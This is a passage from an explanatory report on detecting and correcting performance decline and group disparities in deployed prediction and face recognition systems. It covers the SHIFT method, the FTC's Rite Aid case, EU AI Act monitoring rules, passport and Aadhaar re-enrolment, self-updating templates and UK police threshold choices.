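A model's own decisions can also cause labels to go missing. A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, so if a model wrongly rejects more and more good borrowers from one district, the loan records won't show these errors. In a hospital, a high risk score may lead staff to treat a patient earlier and prevent a death, which makes the prediction look like a false alarm. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject, which costs money but supplies some of the missing outcomes. A hospital could not ethically withhold treatment from a random sample of high-risk patients.

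### Searching for the group that got worse

A fixed list of groups may leave out the one that is failing. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh et al.) introduces SHIFT, a method that searches for failing groups by comparing a model's errors in two labelled datasets, such as records from two years or two hospitals.

The analyst first chooses a minimum group size, ε, and a tolerance, τ. A group must make up at least a fraction ε of each dataset, and τ is the smallest rise in the error rate worth acting on. Without these limits, a large search would always find some tiny group with a trivial rise.

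SHIFT then separates two causes of decline. Write Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) for the model's average error on people with features x in the old and new data, and E₀ and E₁ for averages over the people in each. For any group A,

change in error = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A].

The part in parentheses is the effect of covariate shift, since it changes the mix of people in the group but keeps the old error for each kind of person. The last part is the effect of outcome shift, where the error changes for people with the same features.

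Suppose that half of a hospital's patients over 70 were once simple cases, with an error rate of 10 per cent, and half were complex cases, with a rate of 30 per cent. The average was 20 per cent. Now 70 per cent are complex, and the rate for complex cases has risen to 40 per cent, so the average is 31 per cent. The change in mix alone would have raised the average to 24 per cent, so covariate shift accounts for 4 points of the increase and outcome shift for the other 7. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the outcome shift would count as harmful.

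SHIFT tests the two causes separately. Each test starts from the assumption that no group of the minimum size has lost more than the tolerance through that cause, and raises an alarm if the data contradict this. The two causes may harm different groups that need different remedies.

SHIFT splits the data to avoid mistaking chance for decline. It uses one part to estimate how the errors have changed and to pick a candidate group, and the other to test whether that group got worse. Unlike Ji and colleagues' search of insurance claims, it defines groups only by features known in advance. SHIFT's result is therefore much stronger evidence than theirs that a group exists and that an operator could recognise its members.

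If a test raises an alarm, a second stage looks for the variables responsible. It calculates how much decline a change in one or a few variables would produce, and keeps that change as a possible explanation unless the data clearly contradict it. With little data, many wrong explanations will remain, so Singh and colleagues leave the final diagnosis to a human expert.

Even so, SHIFT can miss a real decline. In one simulation, outcome shift affected about 8 per cent of people, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the shift in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 26 and 6 per cent for two standard tests. It detected covariate shift in a similar group in 94 per cent of trials.

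### What SHIFT found

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to two models that had moved from one place to another.

| | Public health insurance | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on | 3,166 people in Nebraska | Heart failure patients at an academic hospital |
| Applied to | 12,000 people in Louisiana | Heart failure patients at a hospital that treats people regardless of ability to pay |
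| Minimum group size | 5% | 5% |
| Tolerance | 5 points | 2 points |
| Overall loss of accuracy | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Loss in a detected group | 19.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Group's share of the new data | 50.6% | 41.8% |

The insurance model lost the most accuracy for people who were unemployed or whose parents were not in the labour force, which is plausible because health insurance in the United States often depends on employment. This group made up half of Louisiana's data, so it was not a small minority whose decline an average could hide. In the hospital case, a loss of 15.4 points among 41.8 per cent of patients is roughly enough to explain the overall decline.

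The hospital case is also the better example of a useful diagnosis, because it revealed a data error that could be corrected without the expense of retraining the model. The second stage flagged the number of emergency department visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals' data systems had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift no longer detected a significant decline in any group.

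The table compares two ways to update the insurance model with 2,000 cases from Louisiana. The general update retrained the model on all the features and used the new version for everyone. The targeted update used demographic variables to adjust the old predictions, but only for the group that SHIFT had detected. The figures are AUCs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Everyone | Group that the original model failed | Group that the general update failed |
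|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 (0.670–0.714) | 0.590 (0.553–0.623) | – |
| General update | 0.730 (0.710–0.750) | 0.673 (0.640–0.704) | 0.418 (0.246–0.592) |
| Targeted update | 0.748 (0.728–0.768) | 0.677 (0.644–0.704) | 0.664 (0.468–0.836) |

The general update improved the average but left one group with an AUC of 0.418, worse than ranking its members at random. Such a group would be easy to overlook, because the update also helped the people it was meant to help. But the intervals in the last column are very wide and overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The comparison also favours the targeted update, because the researchers chose the group for its poor results under the general update.

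In a third case, a language model classified online comments as toxic or not. Its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower for comments that mentioned women than for other comments. SHIFT nonetheless found a group of at least 5 per cent of the comments in which covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. These comments more often discussed politics, society, race and identity.

None of the three cases followed one system over time. Two hospitals can differ from each other more than one hospital changes in five years, so a slow decline may be harder to find than these results suggest. SHIFT also needs labels from both datasets, and can only find groups that the recorded features describe. Singh and colleagues recommend a group size of at least 100 cases. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, that means about 10,000 labelled cases from each period.

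### Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, alleged in a court complaint that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did little of this monitoring when it used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid settled the case without admitting or denying most of the allegations.

Rite Aid's software compared camera images of people entering its shops with a gallery of at least tens of thousands of enrolled people. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, and many alerts included an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before or after introducing it. The company generally kept enrolment pictures indefinitely, so there was no limit on the age of the gallery's templates.

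Employees could eventually mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. But between December 2019 and July 2020, they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. If half of the recorded outcomes had been bad matches, the share among all alerts could have been anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent, depending on how many of the unrecorded alerts were also bad matches.

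Rite Aid could have detected many of the errors without these labels. More than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 came so soon after a distant alert for the same person that one individual was unlikely to have caused both. One picture from a shop in the Bronx, New York, led to over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match. A weekly list of the enrolments with the most alerts would have exposed this picture.

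The logs also contained warning signs for particular groups. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low match scores than alerts in mainly white areas. Alerts for enrolled people with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low scores. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, so the scores suggest more false matches in those groups. The complaint compares scores, which do not give an error rate on their own, although the Federation of American Scientists describes the finding as higher false positive rates in Black and Asian areas.

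Nobody can tell from this evidence whether the system got worse over time, because Rite Aid had no accuracy figures from the start. An operator who wants to detect decline later has to measure each group's error rate at launch.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. If it later uses any biometric security system there, it has to:

- test the system before use and at least once a year, under realistic conditions, and measure any statistically significant differences in error rates by race, ethnicity, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination;
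- record whether it judged each match or alert to be wrong;
- review the gallery at least monthly and remove pictures linked to two or more errors;
- set a time limit for keeping biometric data, normally no more than five years, taking into account how the passage of time affects errors.

These rules cover most of what a monitoring programme needs, but they do not set a minimum sample size. A test with few people in each group could easily find no statistically significant difference, even if one group had several times the error rate of another. The people tested must also consent, so they may differ from those who normally enter the shops.

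### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The FTC's order binds only one company, whereas *Chapter IX* of the EU AI Act sets a general duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This post-market monitoring must follow a written plan. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data from law-enforcement users, even though errors in a police face search can do great harm. The article on monitoring also doesn't mention error rates by group, sample sizes or alarm levels.

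The duty has little practical effect yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |
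| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

These rules will generally not apply to a passport gate that only verifies a claimed identity, because the Act excludes such verification from its list of high-risk uses.

The European Union's amendments also exempt high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. Providers can keep selling new, unchanged copies of an exempt system. A private hospital could therefore still be using a 2025 model in 2035 without its provider having any monitoring duty under the Act, although medical device laws may impose their own. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to redesign an outdated model, because a significant change would make it subject to all the requirements.

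## Re-enrolment and automatic template updating

If monitoring shows that old templates are causing a group's errors, the direct remedy is to capture new ones. Passport offices do this on a fixed schedule. An operator can also ask people for a new sample when their scores fall, or let the software update templates from the samples people give in ordinary use.

### Passport renewal

American and British passports last ten years for adults and five years for children under 16. German passports last six years for people under 24 and ten years for everyone else.

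A US passport issued at 13 therefore expires at 18, before its photograph reaches the ten-year gap at which an algorithm in Grother's figures missed about one in five people enrolled in their early teens. But a passport issued at 16 lasts until 26, and a boy's face can change a good deal in that time. Germany's rule covers those years better. Even five years may be too long for small children. At the stricter threshold, the best matcher in Bahmani and Schuckers' study rejected 15 per cent of genuine comparisons after three years.

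In IREX VI, the study of iris ageing, NIST's researchers treat measurements of a trait's stability as the basis for re-enrolment schedules, and give the face on a passport as their example. The calculation is simple if genuine scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the average score starts at μ and falls by r points a year, the standard deviation is σ and the threshold is T. The issuer tolerates a false non-match rate (FNMR) of m, and a share m of any bell curve lies more than z standard deviations below its average. For an m of 1 per cent, z is 2.33. The FNMR reaches m when the average score has fallen to T + zσ, so the longest acceptable interval in years is

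t = (μ − T − zσ) ÷ r.

The table uses invented scores with a threshold of 40 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Group | Average score at enrolment | Fall per year | Years until FNMR reaches 1% | FNMR after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring adults | 75 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 0.1% |
| Typical adults | 70 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.6% |
| Low-scoring adults | 67 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.4% |
| Children | 70 | 2 | 3.4 | 15.9% |

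If everyone had to renew every ten years, high-scoring adults would renew more than twice as often as necessary, and the gate would still reject nearly one child in six by the end of that period. A renewal period short enough for the children would make high-scoring adults renew seven times as often as necessary.

The issuer must also decide whether the 1 per cent limit applies at the end of the interval or on average over it. Errors are so rare in the first few years that an average limit would allow the children an interval of 5.6 years instead of 3.4, but by the end of it the gate would be rejecting 3 per cent of their attempts.

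Better software lengthens every re-enrolment interval, as the newer matcher did for the Florida mugshots. A company with one matcher can recalculate its schedule after each upgrade, but a passport office has less freedom because other countries' border gates check the same photograph with different software and thresholds.

Renewal also fails to update the template if the applicant sends in an old picture, as some of the US visa applicants in Best-Rowden's data did.

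### India's compulsory updates

India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a 12-digit identity number, which welfare offices and other organisations can check against the person's face, fingerprints or irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the system and had issued about 1.42 billion numbers by August 2025, according to a ministry's answer to parliament (Lok Sabha, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards*, 2025).

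UIDAI takes only a photograph and personal details from children under five, because their fingerprints and irises are still developing. Families must bring the child back for updates at five and 15 (News On AIR, *UIDAI creates record by completing more than 2cr biometric updates*, 2026). For fingerprints and irises, the "update" at five is a first enrolment, so only the one at 15 replaces an old template. Faces change quickly in the ten years between the two updates. UIDAI requires no updates after 15, although it encourages adults to renew. Someone who enrolled as an adult when Aadhaar began in 2010 could still have a template from that year.

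Aadhaar biometric updates used to be free only at ages 5 to 7 and 15 to 17, and otherwise cost 125 rupees, according to Business Today's *UIDAI waives biometric update fees for 6 crore children aged 7-15* (2025). UIDAI waived the fee from October 2025 for children aged 7 to 15, a group of about 60 million by the estimate in a government press release, PIB's *UIDAI Waives Charges for Aadhaar Biometric Updates for Children Aged 7–15* (2025). The waiver was due to last a year, but Chundawat (2026) reports in *Free Biometric Update for Childrens Aadhaar Until 2027* that UIDAI has extended it to 30 September 2027.

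Official figures for the backlog vary widely. In July 2025, Yadav's *UIDAI To Begin Biometric Updates For Children Via Schools* (2025) reported that 70 million people had not completed the update. A month later, PIB's *UIDAI Calls on Schools across India* (2025) put the number of pending updates at about 170 million. The larger figure may include people who missed the update at 15, but neither source explains the difference.

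UIDAI began a drive in schools in September 2025. It had reached about 12 million children by March 2026, according to PIB's *Over 100000 Schools have been saturated by UIDAI special drive* (2026), and more than 20 million by August, or about 12 per cent of 170 million. But more than 20 million Indian children turn five every year, and a similar number turn 15, so the school drive alone probably did not keep pace with the new updates due. Families can also go to ordinary enrolment centres, so the backlog may still have shrunk. In Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, 25 million children had an update pending in October 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

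### What happens to people who miss an update

PIB warns that a child with an outdated record may have trouble claiming benefits or registering for university entrance examinations. The updates are meant to keep children recognisable, but UIDAI may deactivate the identity number of a child who still has not had the first one after the age of seven, according to Nagaland Post's *Govt urges Aadhaar biometric update for kids aged 5–7*.

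The law bars organisations from refusing a service to someone who is unable to authenticate, and requires them to tell the person about other ways to prove identity. *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (The Indian Awaaz, 2026) reports that an October 2026 notification included the same protections for one scholarship scheme. *Maharashtra students who haven't updated Aadhaar IDs won't lose benefits* (Mishra, 2026) reports that 550,000 students in the state had not updated their Aadhaar records by July 2026, but that the state's education minister said none had lost benefits.

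Such assurances are hard to check against official data. In 2025, a member of parliament asked whether any survey had measured how many genuine claimants lose benefits because of failed biometric checks. The ministry's answer, in the Lok Sabha record, describes alternatives to fingerprints but mentions no survey.

Independent researchers have found people being excluded in practice. Ngullie (2026), in *The Social and Ethical Implications of Aadhaar in India's Public Distribution System*, reports from fieldwork in Nagaland that Aadhaar had shut some people out of the subsidised food system. LibTech India's *Aadhaar, Digital Rights and Welfare Delivery* (2026) records a two-day meeting on similar exclusions in several states. Old templates are only one possible cause of these exclusions, along with misspelt names and poor network connections, so we can't tell from these sources how many people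 a timely update would have helped.

For some people, a new capture would not help. Down To Earth's *Weathered hands, worn rights* describes Chunni Bai Salvi, whose fingerprints had worn away with age and construction work. Her ration dealer used to get round this by sending a one-time password to a phone. Then the government required everyone on a ration card to complete a biometric check known as e-KYC, and her son was told only that nothing could be done until she completed it. Re-enrolling her fingers would record the same worn skin, so she needs a different trait, such as the iris or face, or a non-biometric check.

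The e-KYC programme also suggests who fails to appear when a government asks everyone to come in person. India Development Review's *Infrastructures of exclusion* reports that 75.69 per cent of ration card holders had completed it by March 2025. The figure was 98.2 per cent in Karnataka but 6.6 per cent in Delhi, so much of the shortfall was administrative. Distance and work also matter. The Wire's *Odisha data gaps and faulty e-KYC implementation leave migrants struggling for ration* describes Gouranga Nayak, a migrant security guard who rushed home for the check and feared he would lose his job for taking unauthorised leave.

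Uneven attendance can make a renewal campaign look more successful than it is. Suppose a system serves 900 office workers, with an error rate of 4 per cent, and 100 manual workers, with an error rate of 20 per cent. A new template cuts the rate to 1 per cent for office workers and 10 per cent for manual workers. 90 per cent of the office workers come to renew, but only 40 per cent of the manual workers do, because they would lose a day's pay by attending.

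| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 4% | 1.3% |
| Manual workers | 20% | 16% |
| Everyone | 5.6% | 2.8% |

The average error rate has halved, but the system now fails manual workers 12 times as often as office workers, up from five times.

An operator already holds everyone's enrolment date, so it can work out who has not renewed and go to them. India's school drive does this by linking the Aadhaar and school databases, so each school can see which pupils have an update pending. UIDAI has also engaged a behavioural research consultancy to raise uptake, according to Digital India's *UIDAI to use behavioural insights to enhance adoption of Mandatory Biometric Update*. Reminders probably help families who have forgotten. They will do less for those put off by the process, which CDFI, an Indian organisation that studied Aadhaar updates, describes as cumbersome and slow. School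 visits also miss children who are not in school, who may be the ones who need benefits most.

### Prompting renewal when scores fall

Under a fixed schedule, people re-enrol at set times regardless of how well the system still recognises them. An operator that keeps match scores can instead ask each person to re-enrol when their scores decline.

A single low score is a poor reason to renew a template, because anyone can blink or turn their head. Suppose one traveller's scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the gate rejects scores below 40. If the operator asked for a new photograph after any score below 55, this traveller would be asked on about one visit in 15, even though the template is fine. The average of five scores has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so it would fall below 55 about once in 2,500 times. If the traveller's true average dropped to 50, the gate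 would reject 16 per cent of attempts, and the average of five scores would trigger a renewal 87 per cent of the time.

The average has to include rejected attempts. If it left them out, as the iris kiosks' logs did, it would miss much of the decline in people near the threshold. Repeated retries are a useful second trigger.

A low score can also mean that the person is an impostor. An operator should therefore never let someone replace a template just because the system has stopped recognising them, since a thief with a stolen document could use this to replace the owner's template with their own. An officer needs to confirm the person's identity in some other way first. If many people's scores drop at one gate in the same week, the operator should check the camera and lighting before re-enrolling anyone there.

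Triggered renewal works best for frequent users. Many users of the iris kiosks had too few recognitions to average over five, so their templates still need a maximum age. At a passport gate, the operator also can't replace the photograph on the chip, and could only respond to a trigger by advising the traveller to apply for a new passport early.

### Templates that update themselves

Re-enrolment takes time, and users may find it intrusive. Researchers have therefore worked since about 2005 on software that updates templates without anyone's help. Orrù, Marcialis and Roli (2019), in *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition*, describe the basic algorithm:

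1. The operator enrols each user under supervision and stores at least one template.
2. The software sets an updating threshold, stricter than the threshold for letting someone in.
3. During ordinary use, it collects a batch of new samples and compares each one with the stored templates.
4. If a sample passes the updating threshold, the software labels it as belonging to the user with the closest template and adds it to that user's set. It discards all other samples.
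5. The process repeats with the next batch, using the enlarged set of templates.

Some versions replace an old template instead of adding to the set. Either way, the software treats its own confident decisions as correct, because nobody checks the labels.

The algorithm learns only from samples it accepts, so it is least helpful to people whose appearance has changed most. Suppose a system lets people in at a score of 40 and updates the template at 60, and each person's scores have a standard deviation of 10.

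| Person's average score against the stored template | Attempts rejected | Attempts that update the template |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 40 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 84% | 0.1% |

The system replaces the template on most visits for someone with an average score of 70, who hardly needs it, but almost never for someone with an average of 30, who needs it badly. The few samples from the lower-scoring person that do pass are those most like the old template, so they do little to correct it.

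The effectiveness of automatic updating depends on how often a person uses the system. Someone who unlocks a phone every day changes very little between updates, so the template can follow years of gradual ageing. A traveller who returns after eight years may score below the updating threshold. Automatic updating could therefore widen the gap between regular and occasional users.

### When a template drifts towards somebody else

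A wrongly accepted sample can become part of the template. In a simplified example, a person's appearance is a position on a line, with a woman usually at 0 and her sister usually at 10. The software accepts any sample within 4 of the current template, then replaces the template with that sample.

| New sample | Distance from template | Template afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The woman in new glasses, at 3 | 3 | 3 |
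| Her sister in poor light, at 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Her sister as usual, at 10 | 3.5 | 10 |

No step exceeded the limit, but the template now matches the sister. After the second sample, the system would already reject the woman on an ordinary day. If the software added templates instead of replacing them, both the woman and her sister could get in.

Extra templates also give every impostor more chances to match. If the comparisons were independent, a false match would be nearly 20 times as likely with 20 templates as with one. But one person's templates resemble each other, so the real increase will be smaller.

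A stricter updating threshold keeps out impostors, but Orrù and colleagues point out that it also excludes genuine faces that have changed a lot. A looser one admits more of both. If a system's false match rate were 10 or 15 times as high for one group as for another at the same threshold, it would also add other people's faces to that group's templates more often.

### Experiments on choosing templates

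An early paper, *Biometric Template Selection* (Jain, Uludag and Ross, 2003), proposed two methods for choosing which fingerprint impressions to keep as templates. DEND groups a finger's impressions into clusters and picks templates that represent their variety, while MDIST picks the impressions most similar to all the rest. *Biometric template selection and update* (Jain, Ross and Uludag, 2004) tested both methods on 50 fingers with 200 impressions each, and both did better than choosing templates at random. It also used them to update templates, selecting either from the new impressions only or from old and new together.

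Those researchers knew which finger had made each impression. Orrù, Marcialis and Roli applied similar methods to faces whose labels came from the software itself. MDIST kept the share of impostors among the templates close to zero, while their version of DEND, which keeps the samples that differ most, let many in. Keeping varied samples helps when they all come from the right person, but otherwise the most unusual samples are also the most likely to come from someone else.

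A third method, based on the K-means clustering algorithm, did about as well as MDIST. It divides all the samples into as many clusters as there are users, finds the cluster that holds most of a user's samples, and keeps the few nearest its centre. Both methods generally had lower error rates than a system without updating. However, the researchers divided each dataset into batches at random rather than by date, so the test measures how well the methods handle varied photographs but not whether they can keep recognising a face as it ages.

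Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, kept the photographs in chronological order. They used pictures of 46 people who had photographed themselves daily, for periods ranging from less than a year to 12 years, and posted the results on YouTube. The first five pictures of each person served as templates. The researchers divided the rest into nine batches, updated the templates with one batch at a time and tested them on the next. The table gives the average equal error rate, which is the error rate when false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

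| Face software | No updating | Basic self-updating | Updating with K-means selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, 128 numbers per template | 2.54% | 2.70% | 0.62% |
| FaceNet, 512 numbers per template | 15.78% | 16.58% | 8.94% |
| BSIF, an older hand-designed method | 16.50% | 18.28% | 7.12% |

Basic self-updating was less accurate than not updating at all, with all three kinds of software. The differences were small compared with the variation between batches, but the share of impostors among the templates also grew, which probably explains the loss of accuracy. The researchers set a rather loose updating threshold, at a false match rate of 1 per cent, and a stricter one might have done less damage.

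K-means selection cut the error rate by between two-fifths and three-quarters. The gain may have come from replacing five pictures taken close together with five more typical ones, rather than from keeping up with ageing faces. If ageing had been the main problem, the error rate of the original templates should have risen without updating, but with the first version of FaceNet it fell from 3.51 per cent on the first batch to an average of 2.54 per cent on the later ones. If the choice of pictures explains the gain, an operator could get the same benefit by taking better ones at enrolment.

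The 2020 paper also claims that automatic selection suits such systems better than selection by a human operator. But the researchers only simulated the operator, by choosing at random from samples the software had already labelled, on the grounds that a person's choices are unpredictable. A real operator would be much more likely to notice a picture of somebody else.

Keeping the most typical samples disadvantages people whose appearance changes suddenly. Suppose a man has five templates from before an injury and the system accepts two pictures taken after it. The centre of the seven will lie near the older five, so the software may discard the new pictures as unusual. The new pictures will eventually outnumber the old ones if he uses the system often enough and it keeps accepting him.

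Ajita Rattani and others linked all the samples in a network according to how well they match one another, a method Orrù and colleagues included in their comparisons. A changed face that no longer resembles the enrolled template can then qualify through an intermediate picture that resembles both. This could help people for whom basic self-updating fails, but a chain of resemblances, like the one between the two sisters, can also lead to another person. The simpler K-means method did better in both studies.

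### Confirming identity in another way

The most reliable remedy is to confirm who gave the sample by some means other than the template that needs updating. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (2012) notes that supervised updating guarantees that no impostor's data enters the template. In practice, this guarantee depends on the supervisor identifying people correctly. Supervised updating does not require a high match score, so even someone whose face has changed completely can get a new template.

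Users can supervise some updates themselves, without an appointment with an officer. Apple's Face ID can add a new capture to its stored data if it narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user then enters the passcode. It therefore learns from some of its own rejections, which the basic algorithm never does. However, if a relative knows the passcode and looks similar enough, their features could gradually become part of the template.

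A second biometric trait can serve the same purpose through a method called co-updating. If a traveller's fingerprint matches strongly, the system can store the new face image even though the face scored poorly. This helps only people whose other trait still matches, so it would not help a bricklayer with worn fingertips and an outdated photograph.

*Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (2012) adapts the idea to a single trait. The system keeps two references for each user and updates both, by different methods, whenever it accepts a sample. The two references may produce different errors, but an impostor who is accepted can still affect both because they learn from the same samples. A second trait, such as a fingerprint, would provide separate evidence of identity.

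An operator can also keep the original enrolment sample and require every new template to match it at least moderately well. In the example of the two sisters, a rule that templates must stay within 5 of the woman's original position would have blocked both of the sister's samples. The rule also limits how much ageing the template can follow, so the operator still needs to re-enrol people from time to time. Keeping earlier templates lets the operator undo a bad update but requires storing more sensitive data.

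### Refreshing training and test data

A hospital risk model or a chatbot has no personal templates to renew. The nearest equivalent is adding recent cases to the operator's training and test data. A mistake in this update can affect everyone the model is used for.

Some systems use the model's own confident predictions as labels for new training data, as self-updating face recognition software does. For example, a filter for abusive comments might learn from those it confidently classes as abusive or harmless. If comments in new slang get middling scores, none of them enter the training data and the filter doesn't learn the slang. If the filter confidently misclassifies a harmless expression as abuse, it will train on that error and make it more often. People need to label some of the uncertain comments, which are equivalent to the faces that score below the updating threshold.

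Labels from real outcomes avoid this problem but may cover only the people the system still serves. Suppose group B makes up 10 per cent of a company's users, and half of them leave because the model serves them badly. The unchanged model will then look better when tested on the remaining users, as it does when travellers give up on a gate. If the company also retrains on recent users, group B will supply only about 5 per cent of the examples instead of 10, and the next model may serve it even worse.

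To avoid this, the company can sample from everyone entitled to use the service, including people who have left or whom the model turned away. It can also set a minimum number of cases for each group and report results on both the old and new test data. Keeping old training examples from group B prevents the group from disappearing from the data, much as choosing templates from both old and new fingerprints preserves earlier ones. But if the right answers for people in group B have since changed, the model will learn the wrong ones from the old examples, and the company will have to find current cases.

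## Changing thresholds, recalibrating and replacing the model

New photographs and new training cases take time to collect, and they won't help if the fault lies in the software or its settings. An operator can also move the threshold, correct the scores or replace the model. Moving the threshold is the quickest, because one setting changes everyone's results at once. UK police moved theirs in 2024 and reversed the change a month later.

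### A threshold raised and lowered again

UK police can search about 19 million custody photographs, taken when people are detained, through the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an accuracy test. The search image is typically a still from CCTV or a phone. Software from the German company Cognitec returns a list of possible matches. A trained operator and an investigating officer then review the list, and the officer must look for other evidence before acting on a match.

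The National Physical Laboratory tested this software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) with photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of women and men from three ethnic groups. In the table, a hit is a search that returned the right person, and a false alarm is a search that returned someone when the person searched for was not in the gallery.

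| Group | False alarms, threshold 0.7 | False alarms, threshold 0.8 | Hits, threshold 0.8 | Hits, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

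At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had almost 100 times as many false alarms as white women. That ratio is very imprecise because the figure for white women seems to come from a single false alarm in about 800 searches, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

At 0.9 there were no false alarms in any group, but the software now missed 17 per cent of the Black men who were in the gallery, compared with 1 per cent of the Asian men. This trade-off may be worth making for the police, because a miss loses them a lead, while a false match puts someone whose picture is in the gallery at risk. At a passport gate, the same trade-off would mean turning away rightful travellers, more from some groups than from others.

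Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

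The police lost three-quarters of their results, but not necessarily three-quarters of the useful ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cut the hit rate only from 99 to 92 per cent. Suppose the police made a similar change, their images scored like the volunteers', and all 56 matches per 100 searches were correct. About 52 would then have remained. So either most of the lost results were false, or genuine matches score much lower with police images.

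Both explanations are plausible. The volunteers' pictures were generally of good quality and all dated from 2022, whereas a CCTV still may be blurred and a custody photograph may be many years old. If low genuine scores explain the loss, the higher threshold would have removed the most correct matches in searches for people whose photographs were old. Forces could find out which explanation is right only by recording which matches were correct.

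### What has happened since

The Home Office published the test in December 2025. According to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, ministers had known of the bias since October 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had not known of it, and complained about this in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

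The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said that at the operational setting, the software returns a match in over 99 per cent of searches for people who are in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the match rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false alarm rates differ greatly between groups.

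Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. They also found investigators who did not know that a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 per cent of which returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56 per cent recorded before the 2024 change, though the two figures may not count the same searches.

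Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plans for a law on police use of face recognition and a new independent oversight body.

Any new threshold will also need review as the mix of people police search for changes. With equal numbers of searches from all six groups and a threshold of 0.7, 34 per cent of searches for people not in the gallery returned a false candidate. Black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates. The National Physical Laboratory then reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, in which Black women are about 1 per cent of the total. With the same software, threshold and gallery, 13 per cent of searches returned a false candidate,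 and Black women's share of the top-ranked false candidates fell to 9 per cent.

### A threshold for each group

A stricter threshold for everyone reduces hits even in groups that already had few false alarms. The operator could instead set a separate threshold for each group.

In the earlier example of unequal false match rates, two groups' impostor scores centred on 30 and 38, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose both groups' genuine scores centre on 90, with the same standard deviation.

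| Thresholds | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for both | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 70 for A, 78 for B | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| 78 for both | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Separate thresholds equalise the false match rates, but group B's rightful users are now five times as likely to be turned away as group A's. Using a threshold of 78 for both groups removes that difference by rejecting more of group A's rightful users, without reducing rejections in group B.

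The outcome is better if group B scores higher on every comparison, genuine or not, as the Florida tests suggested for African American faces. If B's genuine scores centre on 98, a threshold of 70 rejects 0.3 per cent of its rightful users and a threshold of 78 rejects 2.3 per cent, the same as for A. Both error rates are then equal across the two groups. An operator therefore needs to see both groups' genuine scores before deciding.

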